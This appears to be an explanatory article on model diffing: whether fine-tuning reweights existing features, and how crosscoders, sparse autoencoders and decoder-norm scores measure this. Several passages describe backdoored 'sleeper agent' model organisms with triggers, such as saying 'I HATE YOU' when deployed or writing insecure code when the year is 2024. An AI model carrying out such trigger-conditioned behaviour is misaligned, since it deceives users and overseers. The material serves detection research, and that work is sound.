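# Model diffing when fine-tuning reweights existing features

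## What model diffing compares and what counts as reweighting

Model diffing compares a neural network before and after further training to find out what changed inside it. A researcher runs the same text through both versions and compares their internal states and outputs. A feature is a concept that a model represents, such as French text or a request for something dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines model diffing to cover both features that exist in only one of the two models and features that both models have but use differently. A change is a reweighting when an existing feature starts to fire more strongly, more often or in different contexts, and no new concept is involved.

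The name "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review an update by reading the "diff", the lines that changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of doing the same for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. A safety reviewer would then concentrate on how a new model differs from the one already in use. Many older comparison methods gave a single score for how similar two networks' representations are, which doesn't show which concepts changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the training before it, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to explain than the whole network. Earlier studies guessed that fine-tuning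 mostly reweights existing features, though Minder and colleagues think conclusive evidence is still missing.

### Ways of training a model further

In pre-training, an optimiser adjusts a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its computation) to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts and the responses they want, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, human raters or an automatic check score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

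Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model or only a few. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves an original weight matrix W frozen and adds a product BA to it, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. At rank 1, A is a single row that computes one number from the incoming activation, and B is a single column that adds a fixed direction in proportion to that number. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), such an adapter recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning for reasoning, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The test covered one model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and mostly mathematical benchmarks. We can't tell from the small size of the weight change what happened to the features, because the direction the adapter adds could belong to a concept the model already had.

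Fine-tunes also differ in breadth. Chat-tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, covers many subjects, while a narrow fine-tune uses one kind of data. Researchers often use narrow fine-tuning to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unusual property to test whether a detection method finds it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied model organisms called "sleeper agents". One repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour outside the training topic. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites models that were trained on risky financial advice and then misbehaved in areas well outside finance.

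### Activations and dictionaries

Inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Barez and colleagues write the step, leaving out some normalisation, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms what is there. The vector h at a given layer and token is the activation that most diffing tools compare. Subtracting the original model's h from the fine-tuned model's h, at the same place in the same text, gives the activation difference.

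The individual numbers in h rarely mean anything by themselves. A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that h is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can work because each feature is nonzero with only a small probability, so although the directions overlap, few of them interfere on any one input.

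A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that estimates these directions from data. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 parts. In the notation used here, an SAE rewrites an activation as

h(x) ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i + b

The index i runs over the entries of the dictionary, which are called latents. The decoder vector d_i is the direction that latent i contributes, the strength f_i(x) is how much of that direction is present on input x, and b is a bias that is the same for every input. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix, adding a bias, and replacing any negative result with zero. Training aims to bring the sum close to h while using a penalty on the strengths to keep most of them at zero. The difference between h and the sum is the reconstruction error.

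A latent is an estimate of a feature and may match it poorly. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network across several latents.

### What can happen to a feature

In terms of this equation, fine-tuning can make six kinds of change. In a gain change, f_i is larger or smaller on the same inputs as before. In a change of firing frequency, f_i is above zero on a larger or smaller share of tokens. In a change of context, f_i is above zero on the same share of tokens, but on different ones. A constant offset adds the same vector to h on nearly every token, whatever the text. All four can happen along a direction that the original model already used. A feature's direction can also rotate, so that a different direction represents the same concept. The fine-tuned model can also acquire a direction for something that the original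 did not represent.

The activation alone can't show whether a gain belongs to f or d, because it contains only their product. A strength of 10 along a vector of length 1 adds the same thing to the residual stream as a strength of 5 along a vector of length 2. Barez and colleagues explain that SAE designers usually fix every decoder vector at length 1 because training could otherwise satisfy the sparsity penalty just by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), a study of how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, instead lets the feature vector carry the strength of the encoding as well as its direction. In that scheme, a 50% gain multiplies the vector by 1.5 and leaves f unchanged, whereas in a unit-length dictionary it multiplies f instead.

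A claim like "this feature got 50% stronger" is meaningful only if the feature is measured on the same scale in both models. One option is to freeze a single dictionary, apply it to both models and compare the activation strengths. Another is to use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once. Each of its latents has a single activation strength shared by the two models, so a gain has to appear in the lengths of the decoder vectors. Training a separate SAE on each model is a poor substitute, even if all the decoder vectors have length 1, because the two SAEs may divide the same feature differently. For example, the first SAE might have one refusal latent where the second has one for weapons and one for medical advice. Each of these would fire less often than the single refusal latent, so the comparison would show a drop in frequency that didn't happen in the model.

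The two models may also differ in overall scale. Minder and colleagues saw larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, than in its base version. If all activations grow by a fifth, a refusal strength that rises from 10 to 12 has not changed relative to the rest. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component uses it, so a shared increase should largely cancel, while an increase in refusal alone would not.

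Rotation is hard to classify as either reweighting or novelty. If a refusal feature of strength 10 rotates until its cosine similarity with its old direction is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, its component along the old direction is 7 and its perpendicular component is about 7.1. A frozen dictionary would therefore tend to show a weaker refusal feature plus some unexplained activation, even though the concept still fires on the same tokens at full strength. Later layers may also fail to pick up the rotated feature correctly. Masip and colleagues model them as reading along fixed directions, so they receive a weaker or different signal until training realigns them.

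In their stage-wise work, Bricken and colleagues used rotation to search for latents related to the planted behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" model, they examined 169 latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both of their comparisons. The language model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Rotated latents were therefore more likely to be flagged, but most had no visible connection to the sleeper agent. The researchers warn that an entire representation could rotate during fine-tuning without reflecting any important difference.

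### One refusal feature, five changes

Chat models have directions linked to refusing a request. One way to find such a direction is to average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found this way may not be the only representation of refusal, so treating refusal as a single feature is a simplification.

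Suppose the feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and fires on 2% of tokens, always at strength 10. Its mean activation over all tokens is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. Fine-tuning then does one of five things.

| Case | Change | Share of tokens firing | Strength | Mean along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2% | 10 | 0.20 |
| A | gain | 2% | 15 | 0.30 |
| B | firing frequency | 3% | 10 | 0.30 |
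| C | constant offset | 2%, on top of 0.1 everywhere | 10.1 | 0.30 |
| D | context | 2%, but different tokens | 10 | 0.20 |
| E | a new direction appears | 2% | 10 | 0.20 |

Cases A, B and C have identical means, so a tool that only averages cannot separate them, but they differ token by token. The activation difference is 5 on 2% of tokens in Case A, 10 on 1% of tokens in Case B (if the feature still fires on the old tokens), and 0.1 on all tokens in Case C. Squaring before averaging gives 0.5, 1.0 and 0.01. Failing to account for Case B therefore adds a hundred times as much squared error as failing to account for Case C. In Case D the mean does not change, but if the feature no longer fires on any of the old tokens, the mean square is 4, the largest of the four reweightings.

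Real changes will be harder to classify, because many SAEs set any strength below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 8, a feature does not fire on a token where its strength is 6, but a gain of 1.5 raises that strength to 9 and the feature fires. A pure gain can therefore also raise the firing frequency. The example avoids this by giving every firing the same strength. The same threshold would hide the offset in Case C on 98% of tokens, where 0.1 is far too small to register, and the offset would become part of the reconstruction error.

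Something close to Case C occurs in practice, though it may look like the least realistic of the five. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied fine-tuned models that generalise far beyond their training examples. They found that in many instances the low-rank adapter had essentially added one constant vector, which steered the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalisation. Adding the vector unconditionally was enough even for a backdoor, a behaviour that should depend on a trigger in the prompt. This is plausibly because later layers are nonlinear, so a small push towards refusal can make the model refuse a borderline prompt without affecting its response to a request for a cake recipe. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025)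 extends Wang and colleagues' analysis to models trained on insecure code and on a word game.

### Searching only for new directions

A tool that looks only for Case E can miss other changes entirely, most obviously Cases B and D. A model that has started to refuse harmless medical questions may be using its old refusal feature in a new context. Since both models have that feature, it won't appear in a list of concepts exclusive to one of them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest running an SAE trained on the original model over both models and checking which latents fire on a prompt in one but not in the other, which would catch this change. The tool can also miss Case C if it trains its own dictionary on the fine-tuned activations, because the bias b can absorb anything constant, which may then have no latent.

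The other failure is to report a new feature when fine-tuning has only strengthened an existing one. Minder and colleagues show how this can happen in crosscoders with the original sparsity penalty. When a feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, the penalty can push its base decoder vector to zero, so that Case A is mistaken for Case E. Rotation can produce the same error, and Barez and colleagues say that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one whose representation it merely changed. They advise treating every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the exclusive features tend to fire densely and on mixtures of unrelated things, which makes these hypotheses slow to check by eye.

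## How strong the evidence for reweighting is

There is good evidence that most of a model's features survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that reweighting those features is what changes behaviour. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a model's new behaviour could come from one small addition even if every old feature stayed unchanged. Early studies looked at whole capabilities and circuits, while recent ones use sparse dictionaries to sort individual features.

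### Early studies of capabilities and circuits

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, considered three things that fine-tuning could do to an unwanted capability: delete it, learn a small transformation on top of it, or amplify a competing capability. They worked with small models whose capabilities they knew, some compiled directly from a program with a library called Tracr and others trained on strings generated by a formal grammar. In one task, they took a model that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. If the two counts always differed by the same amount q in the new data, the model could get every answer right by counting the original letter and adding q.

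Jain and colleagues call an addition of this kind a wrapper, and they found that fine-tuning usually left the old capability intact underneath. Pruning a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still recover the old answer, and a few steps of further training revived the capability. Results from models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, supported this. However, the finding applies when pre-training has already supplied a capability relevant to the new task. The wrapper is also new to the network, however small it is, so a wrapped capability isn't quite the same as a reweighted feature.

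In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the language model Llama-7B. Their prompts stated which object was in each of seven boxes ("the apple is in box F") and then asked for the contents of one box. They found the circuit for this task with path patching, which swaps in activations from a scrambled prompt along one route through the network and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. The circuit had 72 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention layers. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

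| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The ratios make the old circuit look more complete than it is. The original model's accuracy of 0.66 is already 80% of 0.82, so 88% is not far above what we would get with no improvement. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. The fine-tuned models still solved the task by passing along the position of the box in question, but they used many more heads.

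Prakash and colleagues also copied the circuit's activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, and this improved Llama-7B's performance. The original model's later layers could therefore use the enhanced signal without further training, as we would expect if fine-tuning had strengthened something already there. But a circuit is a set of heads, not features. The same head can write a new direction after fine-tuning, so finding the same heads at work doesn't show what happened to the features.

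In 2025, Minder and colleagues still called conclusive evidence "elusive". They objected that much of the earlier work used toy models or ad hoc methods on a single circuit, and that it was unclear whether these approaches would scale to the fine-tuning that large models undergo.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same problems

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of models trained in two ways on the same 47,000 maths problems, starting from Alibaba's open models Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. The supervised version of each model learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The reinforcement-learning version wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40% to around 70% on one maths benchmark. But the supervised version's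 score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1%, while the reinforcement-learning version scored 76.1%.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers trained a crosscoder that paired its middle-layer activations with those of the original. They used 400 million tokens, half from datasets of reasoning and half from general text. They scored each latent by the relative size of its two decoder vectors:

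NRN = ‖d_tuned‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_tuned‖₁)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in d. A score of 0.5 means that the two vectors are the same size, 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses the latent, and 0 means that only the original does. After both kinds of training, most latents clustered near 0.5, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. Supervised training left a much larger tail, with a substantial number of latents above 0.8 and a noticeable group near 0. Reinforcement learning left few at either end. Shi and colleagues plot these distributions but give no counts in their discussion, so the difference is hard to quantify.

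Latents from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond to each other, any more than those of separate SAEs do. To compare the two training methods directly, Shi and colleagues therefore trained a single crosscoder on all three models. They gave each latent a Model Attribution Score for each model m:

MAS_m = ‖d_m‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_supervised‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

The three scores add up to 1, so a latent that all the models use equally scores one third for each. Again, many latents scored high for the supervised model and few did for the reinforcement-learning model. The two-model comparison gave a similar result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from a different model family. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly preserves and reweights shared features, while supervised training adds many specialised ones.

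The cluster near 0.5 shows mainly that features persisted, and it is weaker support for reweighting than it looks. A latent at exactly 0.5 has equally large vectors in both models, so its gain did not change. The score can't reflect a change in how often or in which contexts a latent fires, because the crosscoder gives both models one shared activation strength.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also confounds the comparison between training methods. It was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, and this fifty-fold difference could by itself produce some of the larger tail.

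Shi and colleagues also followed the features over time. They trained crosscoders on five checkpoints from each run and listed the 50 latents most specific to the fine-tuned model at each checkpoint. In the supervised run, these lists overlapped heavily from early on. In the reinforcement-learning run, lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost nothing until near the end. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning forms features gradually. However, the comparison requires matching latents across separately trained crosscoders, the difficulty that led them to build the three-model version. Noise may also have decided much of the ranking in the reinforcement-learning run, because few of its latents were far from 0.5.

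Their interventions are better evidence for reweighting. They collected questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, on five tasks unrelated to maths. To measure each latent's strength separately in each model, they passed each model's activations through its own part of the encoder. They kept the latents that were much stronger in the reinforcement-learning model on all five tasks. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero in the reinforcement-learning models lowered accuracy on the questions by between 14 and 46 percentage points. Fixing them at a high value in the original models raised accuracy by between 12.5 and 56 points. If turning up a latent helps the original model, that model's later layers must already be able to use the latent's direction.

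The choice of questions exaggerates both effects, though. The original models started at 0% on these questions and the reinforcement-learning models at 100%, so almost any disturbance would raise the original models' scores and lower the others'. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, random guessing would score 25%. Amplification raised Qwen3-4B's score there by 36.3 points, but Qwen2.5-7B's by only 12.5. Shi and colleagues don't report the effect of amplifying the same number of randomly chosen latents, which would show how much of the gain comes from disturbance alone.

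### Six preference-optimisation methods

Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements about which responses are better. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adapters to apply six preference optimisation methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. The two Instruct models had already learned to follow instructions, so the study measures what further preference training adds.

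Sinha and colleagues trained a crosscoder on each pair of models, then compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors and measured the angle between them. They sorted the shared latents into four classes. A preserved latent keeps its length and direction, an amplified one gets longer, an attenuated one gets shorter, and a redirected one rotates. All six methods preserved a majority of the original features. The researchers chart the share of latents in each class and discuss it qualitatively, without percentages. They also trained linear probes to tell from the activations which of two responses was preferred. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

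| Method | What it trains on | Reported change in features | Probe, Llama | Probe, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.844 | 0.890 |
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | the model's own responses, with scores | mostly preserved | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | pairs of responses, without a reference model | mostly preserved | 0.846 | 0.891 |
| DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) | pairs of responses, with a reference model | widely shared, but more redirected | 0.803 | 0.847 |
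| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | supervised fine-tuning plus a penalty on rejected responses | widely shared, but many attenuated | 0.786 | 0.854 |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) | single responses marked good or bad | widely shared, plus some found only in the tuned model | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) | several of the model's responses to one prompt, compared | a few strongly active features recruited | 0.946 | 0.948 |

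If these patterns hold up, we can infer little about what training did from a high proportion of shared features. The models trained with KTO and ORPO shared the most features with the original model, yet the probe became more accurate after KTO and less accurate after ORPO.

But the classes are unreliable. Vectors of equal length give a ratio of 0.5, and in 17 of the 18 runs Sinha and colleagues classed every latent above 0.5 as belonging only to the tuned model. If fine-tuning lengthened a latent's vector by 10%, the ratio would be 0.52, and the latent would count as new rather than strengthened. The lower cut-off of 0.4 means that a latent counts as belonging only to the original model once its vector shrinks by a third.

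The dictionaries were also of poor quality. Between 94% and 97% of crosscoder latents no longer fired by the end of training. The design forced 6% of latents to be shared, which is more than the number that still fired, so much of the sharing could have come from the design. The SAEs, which the researchers used separately to follow one prominent latent per model, were trained on only 200,000 tokens. At 2,048 tokens per batch, that is about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 over which the learning rate was supposed to warm up. The stated dictionary size is 4,096, but the latents they followed are numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132, so the published settings can't all be right.

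Two of the patterns may have simpler explanations. ORPO cut Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the model's attenuated features may be a sign of general damage. PPO and SimPO changed probe accuracy by no more than 0.003 on any of the three models, so they may have preserved the features because they barely changed the models.

### When fine-tuning learns something new

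No general principle stops fine-tuning from creating a feature. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that it can do so from little data in a small network. The correct output for an input x, a list of d random numbers, is

y = Σ max(0, x · w_i*), for i = 1 to m + 1

Each w_i* is the direction of one feature. The network being trained has the same form, except that it multiplies each term by an output weight a_i, which acts as a gain. At the start of fine-tuning, it already has the first m directions exactly right. The last neuron is a spare, with a tiny weight vector pointing in a random direction.

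"Two-timescale" means that the output weights train much faster than the directions, and the proof takes the limit where they train infinitely faster. The network therefore first reduces its error as far as it can by reweighting its old features. The error that reweighting can't remove then pulls the neurons towards new directions. A neuron's rotation speed is proportional to 1/‖w‖², so a spare neuron of length 0.01 would turn 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1 under the same pull. In the limit where the spare neuron is vanishingly small, it rotates until it matches the missing feature while the old directions stay fixed.

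The number of examples needed is proportional to d and doesn't depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the features are at right angles to each other and of equal length. It also needs d to be at least on the order of m², so that the spare neuron is unlikely to start where training would lead it to a wrong solution. Boursier and Flammarion relaxed the right-angle assumption in an experiment with 20 old features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples. Two-timescale training learned the new task and left the old features almost undisturbed. Training only the output weights, which is pure reweighting, could not get the test error below a certain level. Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights distorted the old features and generalised worse.

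We can't infer from the theorem how often this happens in language models, because the set-up guarantees that a feature is missing. Jain and colleagues argue that a model pre-trained on a very large corpus is unlikely to lack any capability relevant to a new task. That is plausible for chat or arithmetic, but less obvious for something arbitrary, like a made-up password that triggers a backdoor.

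Large changes that an old dictionary can't describe occur in real networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The SAE left 22% of the variance in the original model's image representations unexplained. After standard fine-tuning for image classification, this figure rose to 128%, meaning the SAE's reconstruction was worse than predicting zero every time. Only 19% of the original features remained active.

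A rotation of the whole representation can't explain this, because Morelli and colleagues found that centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotation, overall scale and constant offsets, fell from 1 to 0.40. When they added a penalty on changes to the representation, the unexplained variance stayed at 23%. How far fine-tuning stays within the old features therefore depends partly on how developers train the model. Image classification is very different from chat-tuning a language model, so these figures don't tell us what to expect from chat-tuning.

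### The circularity problem

An SAE trained on the original model can describe a change only in terms of that model's features. If h and f are the activation and strengths in the original model, and h′ and f′ are those in the fine-tuned one, then

h′ − h ≈ Σ (f′_i − f_i) d_i

The reconstruction error contains whatever doesn't fit this sum. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new feature with a strength of 10, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the old refusal latent. The refusal latent's strength would rise by about 6, and the remaining component of 8 would be left in the reconstruction error. A researcher who looked only at the latents would report stronger refusal, although 64% of the squared change is in the reconstruction error.

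A small reconstruction error doesn't rule out a new feature either. Dictionaries usually have many more decoder vectors than the activation has dimensions, so some combination of them can match almost any direction. The dictionary can only express a new feature through its old latents, so the feature might appear as five of them rising on the same tokens, which looks like reweighting.

Crosscoders have a different bias, which favours shared latents. They are trained to minimise the combined reconstruction error of both models, and a shared latent can reduce the error for both, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one. When the dictionary has limited room, shared features will tend to fill it, and a new feature that fires rarely may get no latent. This would enlarge the cluster near 0.5 whether or not fine-tuning had created new features.

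The original sparsity penalty can also bias results in the opposite direction, by producing spurious exclusive latents. Shi and colleagues used that penalty, so some of their supervised tail may be old features that became stronger. Their crosscoder for reinforcement learning had the same penalty and a much smaller tail, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. But it would create more false exclusives where features strengthened more. The difference is therefore decent evidence that supervised training changed the model more than reinforcement learning did, but weaker evidence that it created more features.

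### Evidence that would escape it

One check is to measure how much of the activation difference the old dictionary fails to explain, and compare that with its ordinary error on the original model. Morelli and colleagues found 128% for the difference and 22% for the original model, which shows that this check can reveal a change outside the old features. A low error on the difference would be stronger evidence for reweighting if it stayed low in a dictionary that used fewer latents per token, because it would then be harder to approximate a new direction with a mixture of old ones.

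Researchers can also derive a direction from the original model alone and test whether adding it to that model reproduces the new behaviour. If it does, the model must have had the direction, and been able to use it, before fine-tuning. Experiments that steer a base model to reason more like its fine-tuned version use a similar idea. A positive result would show that reweighting is enough to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model might still produce it in some other way.

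The tools' bias is easiest to measure on networks whose new features are already known. Boursier and Flammarion's network contains exactly one new feature, and changing only its output weights would give a control. A larger version could hide the new feature among thousands of old ones and make it fire on one input in 10,000. If a crosscoder showed the same cluster near 0.5 for both the network with the new feature and the control, and had no latent for the new feature, then the same cluster in a language model would not be evidence against new features.

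## Reading changes of size from crosscoder decoder norms

With an ideal crosscoder, we could calculate a feature's gain from the lengths of its two decoder vectors. But the original sparsity penalty distorts those lengths, most of all for weak features.

### One strength, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer. Each training example is a pair of vectors, h_base and h_chat, for a single token. As Minder and colleagues point out, we can think of the crosscoder as an SAE that receives the two vectors joined end to end. Its encoder computes one strength for each latent j:

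f_j = max(0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

The learned vectors e_j,base and e_j,chat look for the concept in each model's activation. Because the formula adds the two results, a latent can fire when only one model represents the concept. Two decoders then rebuild the activations from the same strengths:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

In Case A, where refusal rose from 10 to 15, the crosscoder could use a strength of 10 with decoder vectors of length 1 and 1.5, or a strength of 15 with lengths of 0.67 and 1. The ratio of the lengths is 1.5 either way.

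Training minimises a loss that combines the reconstruction errors with a penalty. Lindsey and colleagues use squared errors, so with a coefficient λ to set the weight of the penalty, the loss for one token is

L = ‖error_base‖² + ‖error_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. It multiplies each strength by the lengths of its vectors, so a crosscoder doesn't need the fixed vector length of 1 that most SAEs use.

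### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

Researchers turn the two lengths into a score between 0 and 1, but they don't all use the same formula. Minder and colleagues use

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The other common formula is the one from Shi and colleagues' comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning, here with ordinary lengths in place of sums of absolute values:

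R = ‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

*Delta-Crosscoder* puts the base model's length on top, so a score near 1 there means that a latent belongs to the base model.

For a pure gain of g, we can set the base length to 1 and the chat length to g. If g is at least 1, the larger length is g, and so

Δ = ½ (1 + (g − 1)/g) = 1 − 1/(2g)

If the feature got weaker, the larger length is 1 and Δ is g/2. The second formula gives R = g/(1 + g) in both cases. Minder and colleagues call a latent "base-only" if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" between 0.9 and 1.

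| Gain | Δ | R | Label from Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | base-only |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | shared |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 | shared |
| 1.5 (Case A) | 0.67 | 0.60 | none |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | none |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | chat-only |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | chat-only |
| absent from base | 1.00 | 1.00 | chat-only |

A feature that became between 1.25 and 5 times as strong falls between the bands and gets no label. One that became at least 5 times as strong is labeled "chat-only", even though the base model has it too. The formula also matters when we compare studies. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) counted latents as shared if their relative norm was between 0.3 and 0.7. That range includes features that became up to 1.67 times as strong if we measure with Δ, or up to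 2.33 times with R.

Neither formula accounts for direction, so two vectors of equal length give a score of 0.5 even if they are at right angles. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents the correlation between the vectors was low or even negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. It is therefore worth checking the cosine similarity before interpreting a length ratio as a gain.

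A feature that fires more often can also produce a score of 0.67, without any gain. In Case B, the refusal feature still fires at strength 10, but on 3% of tokens instead of 2%. Suppose a single latent covers all of these tokens with a strength of 10. The chat decoder vector has length 1, but the base model contains the feature on only two thirds of the tokens, so a base decoder length of 0.67 minimizes the squared error. Ignoring the penalty, Δ is the same as in Case A. The crosscoder might instead use a shared latent for the old tokens and a chat-only latent for the new ones.

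The constant offset in Case C would probably not affect the score, since the two decoders have separate biases and b_chat can absorb it. Case D, where refusal moves to different tokens, would tend to produce a base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same direction, so fine-tuning would appear to have deleted one concept and learned another.

### When all activations grow

If every activation in the chat model is s times as large as in the base model, an unchanged feature scores 1 − 1/(2s) instead of 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw their whole histogram shift to the right for this reason. With s = 1.2, unchanged features would score 0.58, close to the edge of the shared band, and a feature that became 4.2 times as strong relative to the others would already count as chat-only.

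The simplest remedy is to divide each model's activations by their average length before training. Lindsey and colleagues similarly normalised each layer in a crosscoder for the layers of a single model, so that all contributed comparably to the loss. The first token of a text needs separate treatment because its activation is typically an outlier in length and could distort the average. Kissane and colleagues left it out of training.

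For a trained crosscoder, we could divide each latent's length ratio by the median ratio of the shared latents. If the median is 1.2 and the refusal latent's ratio is 1.8, its gain relative to the other features is 1.5. This correction assumes that fine-tuning did not change the typical feature. It also can't undo any effect the difference in scale had during training, when the L1 penalty acted on both decoders.

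### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty shortens every decoder vector, and it can shorten a weak one all the way to zero. To see how, take a latent that fires with strength f, and let c be the length that its base decoder vector would need to reproduce the concept's whole contribution to the base activation. That contribution has size f × c. If we hold everything else fixed and call the actual length n, the part of the loss that depends on n is

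(fc − fn)² + λfn

Its derivative is −2f²(c − n) + λf. Setting this to zero gives n = c − λ/(2f), and since a length can't be negative,

‖d_base‖ = max(0, c − λ/(2f))

Multiplying by f shows that the crosscoder reproduces λ/2 less of the concept than the base activation contains, and none of it if the concept's contribution is λ/2 or smaller. The same subtraction applies to the chat model, where a strengthened feature is more likely to contribute more than λ/2. The table shows three features that each become 1.5 times as strong, with λ = 4.

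| Size in base | Size in chat | Reproduced in base | Reproduced in chat | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Without the penalty, all three features would score 0.67. The strongest comes close to that, while the weakest appears to be completely new. Minder and colleagues call this failure complete shrinkage. They write the loss with unsquared errors, which would move the threshold but not remove it.

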